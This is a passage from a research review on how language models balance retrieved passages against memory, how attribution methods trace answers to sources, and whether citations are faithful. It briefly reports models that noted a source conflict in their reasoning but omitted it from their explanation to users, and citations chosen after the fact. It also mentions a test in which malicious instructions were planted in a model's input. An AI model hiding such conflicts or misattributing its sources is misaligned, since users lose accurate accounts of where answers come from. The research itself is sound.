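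Memory mattered more when the passages disagreed with one another. When Chen, Zhang and Choi replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the generator gave the original answer on 52% of Natural Questions items and the substitute on 25%. They conclude that it used memory to choose between the conflicting answers. It may also have favored the original answer because the unedited passages were more coherent.

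### Coherent counter-evidence and larger models

Swapping names in a passage can leave details that reveal the edit. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the edited passage names London as the capital of the USA and adds that it has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight models to answer questions without any passages and to explain its answers. For each answer, ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a rival answer. The researchers discarded passages that did not clearly support their answers, and questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own explanation. Finally, they asked each model to choose between its earlier answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

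The models mostly kept their earlier answers when the passages had swapped names, but mostly switched when the contradicting passages were coherent. This suggests that they kept their answers in the first test partly because the fake passages were less coherent.

Xie and colleagues also mixed passages for and against the model's earlier answer. These are the memorisation ratios, in per cent, for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works:

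| Passages supporting the earlier answer | Passages contradicting it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

Xie and colleagues call the tendency to side with the supporting passage confirmation bias. For GPT-4, one supporting passage was enough to offset two contradicting ones. But when the evidence is evenly split, a careful person would also fall back on what they already knew, so a ratio above 50% in the third row is not necessarily a fault. The effect of passage order is harder to justify. With one passage on each side, the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

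The models' "memory" in these experiments includes mistakes. ChatGPT answered 44% of the PopQA questions wrongly without passages, and for some of these questions the rival passage was true. A low ratio can therefore mean either that a model accepted a correction or that it repeated a falsehood from the passage.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated these cases. They collected nearly 1,300 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the passages by varying amounts, multiplying most of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and giving names slight, significant or comical changes. For example, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". The table shows how often models repeated the passage's answer, depending on whether the passage or the model's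 closed-book answer was correct.

| Model | Passage wrong, memory right: repeated the passage | Passage wrong, memory right: kept to memory | Passage right, memory wrong: repeated the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |

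All six models followed correct passages more often than false ones, so they did not copy indiscriminately. But when a passage contradicted GPT-4o's correct answer, the model usually switched to the passage's false one. GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct passages equally often but differed widely in how often they followed false ones, so general ability alone does not explain how readily a model follows its passages.

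Models were less likely to repeat a passage's value the further it was from their own closed-book answer. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg closed-book, although the reference page gave 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the correct passage and 45 mg when given an altered one, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. It also did not repeat 3 mg or 12 mg.

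The model also tended to follow the passage less often when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of that answer. Each 10-point rise in this probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model followed the passage, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed the passage less when the prompt allowed reasonable judgment than when the prompt required it to rely only on the passage.

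Most of these tests supplied a single passage, which probably makes models look more compliant than they would be in ordinary use. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, the share of cases in which GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one fell from 58% to 38%.

### FaithEval and recent models

Wu and colleagues count repeating a false passage as an error, but one part of *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) counts it as correct. Ming and colleagues had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option to each of about 1,000 school science questions. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage says that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use "only the information provided in the context", so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic.

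In the other two parts of FaithEval, the passages either lack the answer or contradict each other. Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released up to September 2024 and found that even leading models often failed to follow the passages, and that larger models were not necessarily better. According to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025), models had particular trouble with the invented science and often answered from common knowledge instead.

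In the newest comparison, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions from Xie and colleagues' data, FaithEval, and a new set covering psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. Before each question, they placed a passage supporting a wrong option, without telling the models whether to follow it.

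The models usually chose the passage's answer on every dataset except FaithEval. They followed the new passages more often than the older ones, especially in psychology. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge most often. So recent models still give up answers they reliably know when a plausible passage contradicts them. The samples were small, with 25 to 50 questions per dataset or subject before filtering.

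Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the passage conflicted with what the model knew. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to give the correct answer.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put false documents into realistic requests. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a patient with a stab wound near the heart. The user wanted help either expanding personal study notes or updating an emergency department's treatment protocol. Models flagged the error less often as the false documents became more plausible, from nearly every response for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible. The models themselves rated plausibility, so a doctor might have ranked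 the documents differently.

When given a false document, GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. The user had asked for help with that particular document, so a model following the document is weaker evidence about retrieval than the multiple-choice results are. The experiment is better evidence of whether a model would tell the user about the conflict.

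### Invented conflicts and real search results

Researchers write most of the passages in these experiments to contradict the model. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such tests predict how models handle text from a real search. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of them from Google and Bing searches. Annotators marked whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The researchers compared DRUID with two artificial datasets: CounterFact, which uses short templates, and Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA.

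About half of the automatically retrieved passages in DRUID took no clear stance or lacked enough information to settle the claim. The artificial datasets have no such passages. Real passages were also longer and contained more hedging.

Hagström and colleagues' measurements only partly support their description of conflicts between passages and memory as rare in retrieved text. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 58% of DRUID's supporting passages contradicted the model's closed-book verdict, compared with 97% of supporting passages in CounterFact and 71% of refuting passages in ConflictQA. Conflicts are less common across DRUID as a whole, because passages without a clear stance cannot contradict a verdict. Everyday questions may produce even fewer conflicts, because DRUID's claims come from fact-checkers, who pick disputed ones.

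Hagström and colleagues measured a passage's effect by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the verdicts "True", "False" and "None" with and without the passage. They express each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probability for "False" rises from 0.4 to 0.7. That is a rise of 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, or 0.5. If "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and "None" from 0.1 to 0.05, each also changes by half of the possible amount in the direction the passage supports. The passage's score is the average of the three shares, 0.5. A score of 1 means that the probabilities shifted as far as possible toward the passage's stance, and a negative score means that they shifted away from it.

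Passages that refuted a claim often had negative scores in the artificial datasets, but real passages rarely did, so tests with invented passages exaggerate how often models reject what they read. These tests also exaggerate how readily models accept supporting passages, which influenced the models more in the artificial data than in DRUID. No single property of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted its influence well. Passages from fact-checking sites had more influence than others, perhaps because they address the claim directly.

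The study covers only fact checking and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 and the older Pythia. But its results are a good reason not to treat a memorisation ratio as an estimate of how often a deployed system ignores its sources.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) summarises this work and a related study of facts that change over time. That study found that passages easily overrode what models knew about facts that never change, but had less influence on facts that change often. This counts against the argument that operators can keep a system current by updating its index, because the facts that change often are the ones they most need to update.

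### Context-aware decoding and other remedies

Several techniques aim to make models follow their passages more closely, and the simplest ones change the prompt. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) reports large improvements from two such changes. The first, called opinion-based prompting, presents the passage as a person's statement and asks what that person would answer. The second adds worked examples with false passages.

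Other methods change how the model picks each word. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, describe a group of methods that contrast a model's predictions with and without the passages. One of these is context-aware decoding. At every step, the model computes the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the passages c in its input and once without them. It then picks the token using adjusted probabilities:

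p_adj(y_t) ∝ p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) × [ p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t) ]^α

Here x is the question, y_<t is the answer so far, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The fraction is greater than 1 for tokens that the passages make more likely and less than 1 for tokens they make less likely. When α is 0, the token probabilities are not adjusted.

Suppose a model has learned the Eiffel Tower's old height, 324 metres, and receives a current page that gives 330. These invented probabilities show the effect, treating each height as one token:

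| Answer | Closed-book | With the passage | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 | 80% | 55% | 35% | 19% |
| 330 | 10% | 40% | 62% | 80% |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The passage makes 330 four times as likely, but without the adjustment the model would still most likely answer 324. The adjustment amplifies the passage's effect enough to make 330 the most likely answer.

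The formula does not account for whether the passage is correct. If the model had learned 330 and the retriever returned an outdated page, the same calculation would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The method also needs two computations for every token, which roughly doubles the computing needed to generate the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested a method that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, and keeps the answer given without the passage if its confidence ranks higher. In tests where either the passage or the model's memory was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But it also raised the rate at which the model stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct passage, from 2.1% to 8.5%. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that methods that make models more factually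 accurate can make them less faithful to their passages.

Newer methods try to adapt to each case. AdaCAD, which Li and colleagues mention, strengthens the contrast when the passage and the model's memory disagree more. Li and colleagues' own method trains a small component to strengthen or weaken parts of the model associated with stored facts as the model writes.

In a benchmark called CUB, Hagström and other colleagues compared such techniques, from prompts to changes inside the model, on the same three datasets. According to Augenstein, no technique was best overall. Larger models made better use of passages on average, but a smaller model with the technique best suited to it could outperform them.

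### Whether rejecting an absurd passage is a failure

When a model ignores invented evidence and answers from its own correct knowledge, FaithEval counts the answer as wrong and ClashEval counts it as right.

The instructions account for part of the difference. FaithEval tells the model to use only the passage, so a model that answers from memory has not followed its instructions. Operators sometimes need this strict compliance. For example, a company's travel policy may contradict common practice, but an employee who asks about it wants to know the policy. Similarly, a reader asking about a novel may want an answer that is true only in the story, such as that wood is magnetic.

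People searching the web usually want to know what is true, but search results can include jokes and errors. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 headlines about Google's AI summaries telling people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. A system that rejected those pages would have served its users better. Repeating false information can do even more harm in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of false clinical evidence to study how models behave when being faithful to a document conflicts with medical knowledge or safety rules.

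Testing models with absurd passages is also a poor way to predict how they handle the errors that matter most. In both ClashEval and the tests by Luo and colleagues, models resisted implausible claims fairly well but often repeated plausible ones. A slightly wrong drug dose is more dangerous than a ridiculous one because the reader is also less likely to notice it.

In many cases a model can report a passage's claim and also correct it. It can state that the document's explanation for the floating branch is magnetism, and add that wood floats because it is less dense than water. The reader then knows what the source contains and is warned about it. The memorisation ratio cannot capture such an answer, because it counts each response as following either the passage or the model's memory.

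An answer like this also shows why a high memorisation ratio is weak evidence that a model ignored its passages. The model clearly processed the claim about magnetism, because it would not have mentioned magnets otherwise. If it had answered only "wood is buoyant", it might still have processed the claim, but the answer would not have shown it.

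## Tracing an answer to its passages through ablation and model internals

A passage can influence a model's answer even when the wording doesn't show it. Some researchers delete parts of the input and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer. Others look inside the model for the computations that carry text from the passages to the answer. Most of this work uses true passages, so it can cover the common case in which the passage agrees with what the model learned in training.

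### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out attribution. An experimenter records the model's answer, removes one passage and calculates how probable the same answer is without it. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the passage's score as the fall in log-probability:

score(i) = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i)

The model does not write a new answer, so the score avoids the random variation between runs that complicated the 2021 experiment. Computing the score takes one pass through the model for each passage and one more for the full set. With long inputs, this can require far more computation than writing the answer did, and *AttriBoT* offers approximations that require less.

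The method breaks down when two passages state the same fact. Suppose a model remembers the Eiffel Tower's old height and receives two current pages, A and B, which both give 330 metres. The model reads both and answers "330 metres". These invented probabilities show what happens when an experimenter removes them:

| Passages in the input | Probability of "330 metres" | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
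| A and B | 96% | |
| B only | 94% | 0.02 |
| A only | 94% | 0.02 |
| Neither | 10% | 2.26 |

Each passage gets a score close to zero, yet without both of them the answer is almost ten times less likely.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. They chose facts that appeared more than once in the pages given to a model. When they hid only the place that annotators had marked as evidence, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they hid every copy they had found, only 20–53% did. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked place was hidden but became wrong when every copy was hidden. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. Yuan and colleagues point out that hiding every copy cannot show which one the model read.

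Retrieval makes such copies more likely because a retriever picks passages that resemble the question and therefore one another. Yuan and colleagues examined a benchmark that supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, and found that 52% of the questions involved a fact that more than one candidate established.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. In the example, A and B would each get half of the 2.26. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes using it to divide credit among document creators, and presents its low scores for repeated information as an advantage because they reward unique material. Those low scores are a drawback for someone who wants to know whether a model used a passage.

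### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sentences at once. It works as follows:

1. Split the passages into sentences and choose the answer, or one statement in it, to explain.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate the probability p of the original answer with each subset in the input, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). This quantity has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model.
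4. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from the sentences present.
5. Use each sentence's weight in that model as its score.

The linear model, called a surrogate because it stands in for the language model, has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i × v_i

where v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, w_i is its weight and b is a constant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit it with LASSO, a kind of regression that sets many weights to zero. They found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so a small number of subsets is enough. In one example they used 32 subsets for a text of 98 sentences, for which leave-one-out would need 99 passes.

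ContextCite handles the two Eiffel Tower pages better because a quarter of its random subsets contain neither. Without LASSO's shrinkage, each page would get a weight of about 2.7, compared with 4.9 if it were the only page with the fact. But with five copies, only one subset in 32 would contain none, and the scores would be low again. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, the marked evidence received about a third of its usual score if the fact was repeated elsewhere.

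To validate the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also added up the weights to predict the effect of new random removals, and checked whether the predictions ranked those removals correctly. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the smaller Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and a news summarisation dataset. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and two measures based on the model's attention and gradients. Attention weights, which show how strongly a model attends to each word of its input, did nearly as well on Llama 3 but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are an unreliable guide to what a model uses.

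In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the input. When the instructions changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. This case is easier than most because the planted text has no duplicate and the model could not have produced the same answer from memory.

### Comparing all the possible next words

Leave-one-out and ContextCite follow the probability of the words that the model wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare its predictions for every possible next token. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and measures the change at each position in the answer with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

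JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_t P(t) × log₂[P(t) / M(t)] + ½ Σ_t Q(t) × log₂[Q(t) / M(t)]

P and Q are the probabilities of each token t with and without the sentence, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 bit if they share no tokens. ARC-JSD adds up the divergences over the whole answer and ranks the sentences by their totals.

The two approaches can disagree. The invented model in the context-aware decoding example gives the old height of 324 metres a probability of 80% closed-book and 55% with a passage that says 330. It writes "324" either way. Leave-one-out gives the passage a negative score, −0.37, because removing it makes "324" more likely. The divergence is 0.09 bits, which shows that the passage had an influence but not that it made "324" less likely.

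Li and colleagues tested Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They counted how often each method's top-ranked sentence was one the dataset marks as evidence. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the methods they compared it with, including ContextCite, and up to three times faster, but ContextCite with 32 subsets needs less computation on long texts. ARC-JSD is meant to find the sentences that caused a model's answer, while the accuracy test uses labels for sentences that support the correct answer. If a model misread an unmarked sentence, a method that correctly traced the error to that sentence would be marked wrong.

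Li and colleagues propose that the system report using no evidence passage if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. They take such scores as a sign that the answer came from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. But the two Eiffel Tower pages could also produce low scores even though the answer depends on them.

A passage that repeats what the model already knows causes a similar problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite, *AttriBoT*'s method and two others on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They trained each model further on a set of documents to teach it their contents, then compared its attribution rankings with those of the original model. For Llama 3, the two rankings had a similarity of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The attribution scores also failed to distinguish between passages the model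 had learned and those it had not.

Trinh and colleagues count the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model already knows the fact. By a strict removal test, though, a low score is correct, since the model no longer needs the passage. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or repeated a fact the model already knew. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested ten attribution methods on claims of known origin and likewise found that deletion-based scores were weak at separating memory from context.

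### Following a copied fact through the model

Examining a model's internals can show whether a fact came from the retrieved passages or from parametric memory, even when either source would have led to the same answer. A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Researchers often treat the feed-forward networks as the main store of parametric memory.

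*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) studied Atlas, a model trained together with its retriever, using about 1,250 questions that the model could answer both with and without a passage. Most of the experiments used one-sentence passages written from templates, such as "The capital of Iran is Tehran."

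Their technique, causal mediation analysis, does rely on a false passage, but it also shows where in the model the passage takes effect. They ran Atlas once with the true passage and once with "Tehran" changed to "Rome". They then repeated the first run with some of its internal vectors replaced by those from the second. The effect of those vectors is the resulting change in

Y = log [ p(false answer) / p(true answer) ]

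If replacing the vectors makes "Rome" much more likely, they carry the copied fact.

Atlas mostly copied from the passage, and nearly all of the effect came from the vectors of the swapped word. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers passed on most of this effect.

Farahani and Johansson then disrupted other words in the passage to see what makes Atlas treat a passage as relevant. The subject ("Iran") and the relation ("capital of") mattered about equally. Atlas's relevance check seems fairly shallow. Asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered "Stockholm" when the passage called Milan the capital of Italy. But it answered "Milan" (with a probability of 98%) when the passage only said that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

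Atlas learned to work with retrieved passages during training, so its behavior may not carry over to ordinary language models. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) examined two models without such training, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). For each of 1,209 facts, GPT-4 wrote a short context that stated the correct answer exactly once.

In one test, Wadhwa and colleagues added noise to the input and then restored the original internal states one at a time. In Llama 2, restoring the feed-forward output at the last word of the question's subject raised the probability of the right answer by 0.2 on average without a passage, but by only 0.0375 with one. They conclude that the model barely uses its memory when a passage is available and takes a "shortcut" through the context.

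The comparison exaggerates the difference because, in the runs with a passage, noise was added to the passage as well as the subject. Restoring one part of the subject would then help less even if the model relied on memory as much as before. The comparison also covers only 50 prompts.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers blocked the attention links between particular words and the position from which the model predicts its answer. Blocking the subject of the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking the answer's words in the passage lowered it by about 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. The passage therefore contributed more to the answer than the question's subject did, although both models had already learned many of these facts. Most of the probability remained after either kind of blocking, so the models had other ways to reach the answer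 and may not have relied on the passage alone.

A follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), found the same pattern in the same two models. It did not test models above 13 billion parameters, longer contexts or real retrieval, leaving these for future work.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified some of the components that do the copying. They hid an unrelated sentence (the "needle") in a long text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. An attention head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle at the moment the model writes it. The head's retrieval score is

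retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all needle tokens

In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. For the needle about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, a model without these heads still wrote fluent sentences but made up a different activity.

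The retrieval heads also matter for more ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about news articles too recent to be in Mistral's training data. Switching off the retrieval heads lowered Mistral's F1 on these questions by as much as 23.1%, but had little effect on benchmark questions that the model answered from memory.

These results suggest another reason why the 2021 generator used its passages so little. Only its last two layers could connect a word to distant text, which left few attention heads that could have copied from most of the passages.

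The retrieval score detects only word-for-word copying, and Li and colleagues object that deployed systems usually paraphrase. When they applied ARC-JSD to individual components, the attention heads that responded most to the key sentence were mostly in the later layers, which partly agrees with Wu and colleagues' results. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the needle test to find the heads it aims to improve. Abbas and colleagues describe a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026) in which a model chose citations by shallow rules while it generated the answer, so citing may depend on a different process from copying.

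### Separating copying from recall

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, used internal signals to detect answers that contradict their passages or lack support in them, although the passages are accurate. They calculate two scores for each token of an answer:

- The external context score takes the passage tokens to which an attention head attends most and measures how similar their vectors are to that of the new token.
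- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers had higher parametric scores, especially in the later layers. The heads usually attended to the right text, but the model lost that information while generating the answer.

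Sun and colleagues combined the scores into a detector and tested it on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | ReDeEP, better version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.746 | 0.729 |
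| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.709 |

The detector beat its rivals by small margins and is too inaccurate to determine where an individual answer came from. Its parametric score may also measure something other than memory. In Atlas, the feed-forward networks helped carry copied words to the answer, so a large change in those networks could mean the model was using its passage. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies that may not be exact.

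### Hidden states with relevant and irrelevant passages

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (February 2026) reported what looks like the opposite of Wadhwa and colleagues' shortcut. They tested Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Llama 4 (17 billion) and Qwen3-Next (80 billion) on four question-answering datasets. They recorded each model's final vector just before it began to answer, when given no document, a relevant one, a distracting one (similar to the question but no help in answering it) or a random one. Random documents moved this vector far from where it was with no document. Relevant documents hardly moved it, even when the model could not answer the question without them.

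Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model knows and often have too little effect on questions it cannot answer. Their accuracy figures suggest a different reading. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 answered correctly. "Known" questions are those the model could answer closed-book.

| Document | Known, base | Known, instruction-tuned | Unknown, base | Unknown, instruction-tuned |
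|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 90.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| Random | 89.4 | 1.7 | 15.6 | 0 |

With a relevant document, the instruction-tuned model answered 65% of the questions it had failed closed-book, even though the vector moved only slightly. The vector may mainly reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline, while choosing between two names may take only a slight shift. The vectors moved furthest on prompts where the model abstained, which supports this interpretation.

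Yeh and Li also found that the vectors for relevant documents moved closer to the closed-book vectors in the later layers. They take this as a sign that memory dominates in those layers, which would fit the high parametric scores that Sun and colleagues found there. But late layers prepare the next word, so two prompts that lead to similar replies should end up with similar vectors whether the answer came from memory or from the documents.

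The table also helps to explain Fasolino's result, in which Llama 3.1 stopped answering when its passages were irrelevant. With random documents, the base version of Gemma 3 still answered 89% of the known questions, but the instruction-tuned version abstained on almost 98% of them. Instruction tuning thus accounts for much of the abstention, though its effect varies between models. The instruction-tuned Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next still answered 39% and 34% of their known TriviaQA questions correctly with a random document. Adding three random documents to a relevant one did little damage, and Gemma 3 still answered 88% of the known questions.

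### How the internal evidence fits the behaviour

The strongest evidence from model internals that generators rely on their passages comes from small models answering short questions, with one brief passage that states the answer. Behavioural tests under similar conditions support this, since models usually repeat a coherent passage even when it contradicts the answer they would give without it. Krishna and colleagues tested long answers from a generator whose training did little to make it use its passages, so evidence of copying in Atlas or Llama 2 does not conflict with their result.

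Larger generators relied more on memory for familiar answers in Longpre and colleagues' tests, so a frontier model may depend less on a passage about a fact it knows than the shortcut in a 7-billion-parameter model suggests. Real search results also differ from template sentences. Farahani and Johansson got similar results when they repeated their main experiments with documents that Atlas had retrieved, but they kept only documents that mentioned the subject and the answer once each. Hagström and colleagues, who did not filter passages this way, found that real supporting passages influenced models less than artificial ones.

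### Which systems these methods can reach

Methods that look inside a model need its weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as GPT and Claude. Leave-one-out and ContextCite need only the probability of a fixed answer after the input changes, while ARC-JSD needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Commercial services that return only text don't provide any of these probabilities.

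If a service lets users supply the passages, they can still remove some, ask again and compare the answers. Yuan and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol. Its correct answers stayed correct 94% of the time when they hid one copy of a fact and 53% of the time when they hid every copy. They ran ContextCite only on an open model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Asking again is a coarser test because it misses changes in probability too small to alter the answer, and some differences between runs are due to chance.

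Users usually cannot run even this test on search assistants that choose their own passages. They see the answer and a list of links, but cannot remove a page from the model's input or check which parts of the page the model received. The company that runs the assistant could do both.

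## Tests of whether citations name the passage that was used

Readers who cannot change the passages given to an assistant can use only its citations to trace where a claim came from. Most evaluations of citations test whether the cited passage supports the claim, but Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the passage also influenced the claim. They call a citation post-rationalised if the model produced the claim from parametric memory and then looked for a passage that seemed to fit.

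A post-rationalised citation can still be correct. For example, a model that already knows Germany's capital might cite a passage that names Berlin as the capital. But it might also cite a passage that only praises Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" appears there. Checking whether the cited passage supports the answer would catch only the nightlife citation.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes models that write text and citations together from systems that write a draft and then add or check citations in a separate step. If a system searches for sources only after it has written the answer, its citations cannot be faithful, because the passages it finds did not influence the answer. Models that cite as they write could be faithful, and most of the experiments below test whether they are.

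Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited passage, the model should either change its claim or rely on other evidence or its memory instead. If someone adds irrelevant passages, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

### Planting a phrase in another passage

To test the condition about irrelevant passages, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages from KILT's Wikipedia snapshot. For each question, the model predicts which passages are relevant and which it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations attached to short phrases.

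The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

In one case, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the two it had cited before.

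| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Runs | New answer still had the phrase | Altered passage cited | Share of answers with the phrase | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues report the rates in the fifth column. They discarded answers that no longer contained the phrase, because a citation for a different statement would not be comparable.

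They summarise the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is easy to misread. The figure is the share of answers in which the model cited an altered passage, not the share of its original citations that were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, both original citations may have been faithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless states that up to 57% of current RAG systems' citations are post-rationalised.

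Some altered passages may also have become real evidence. If a relevant passage describes Apollo Creed but does not name the actor, a reader might reasonably take it as support for the answer once "Carl Weathers" is added at the end. This could be one reason relevant passages received so many more citations than random ones. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the study, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that citing an altered passage might be faithful if the passage contained the whole claim, but they did not expect a phrase of about four tokens to be enough.

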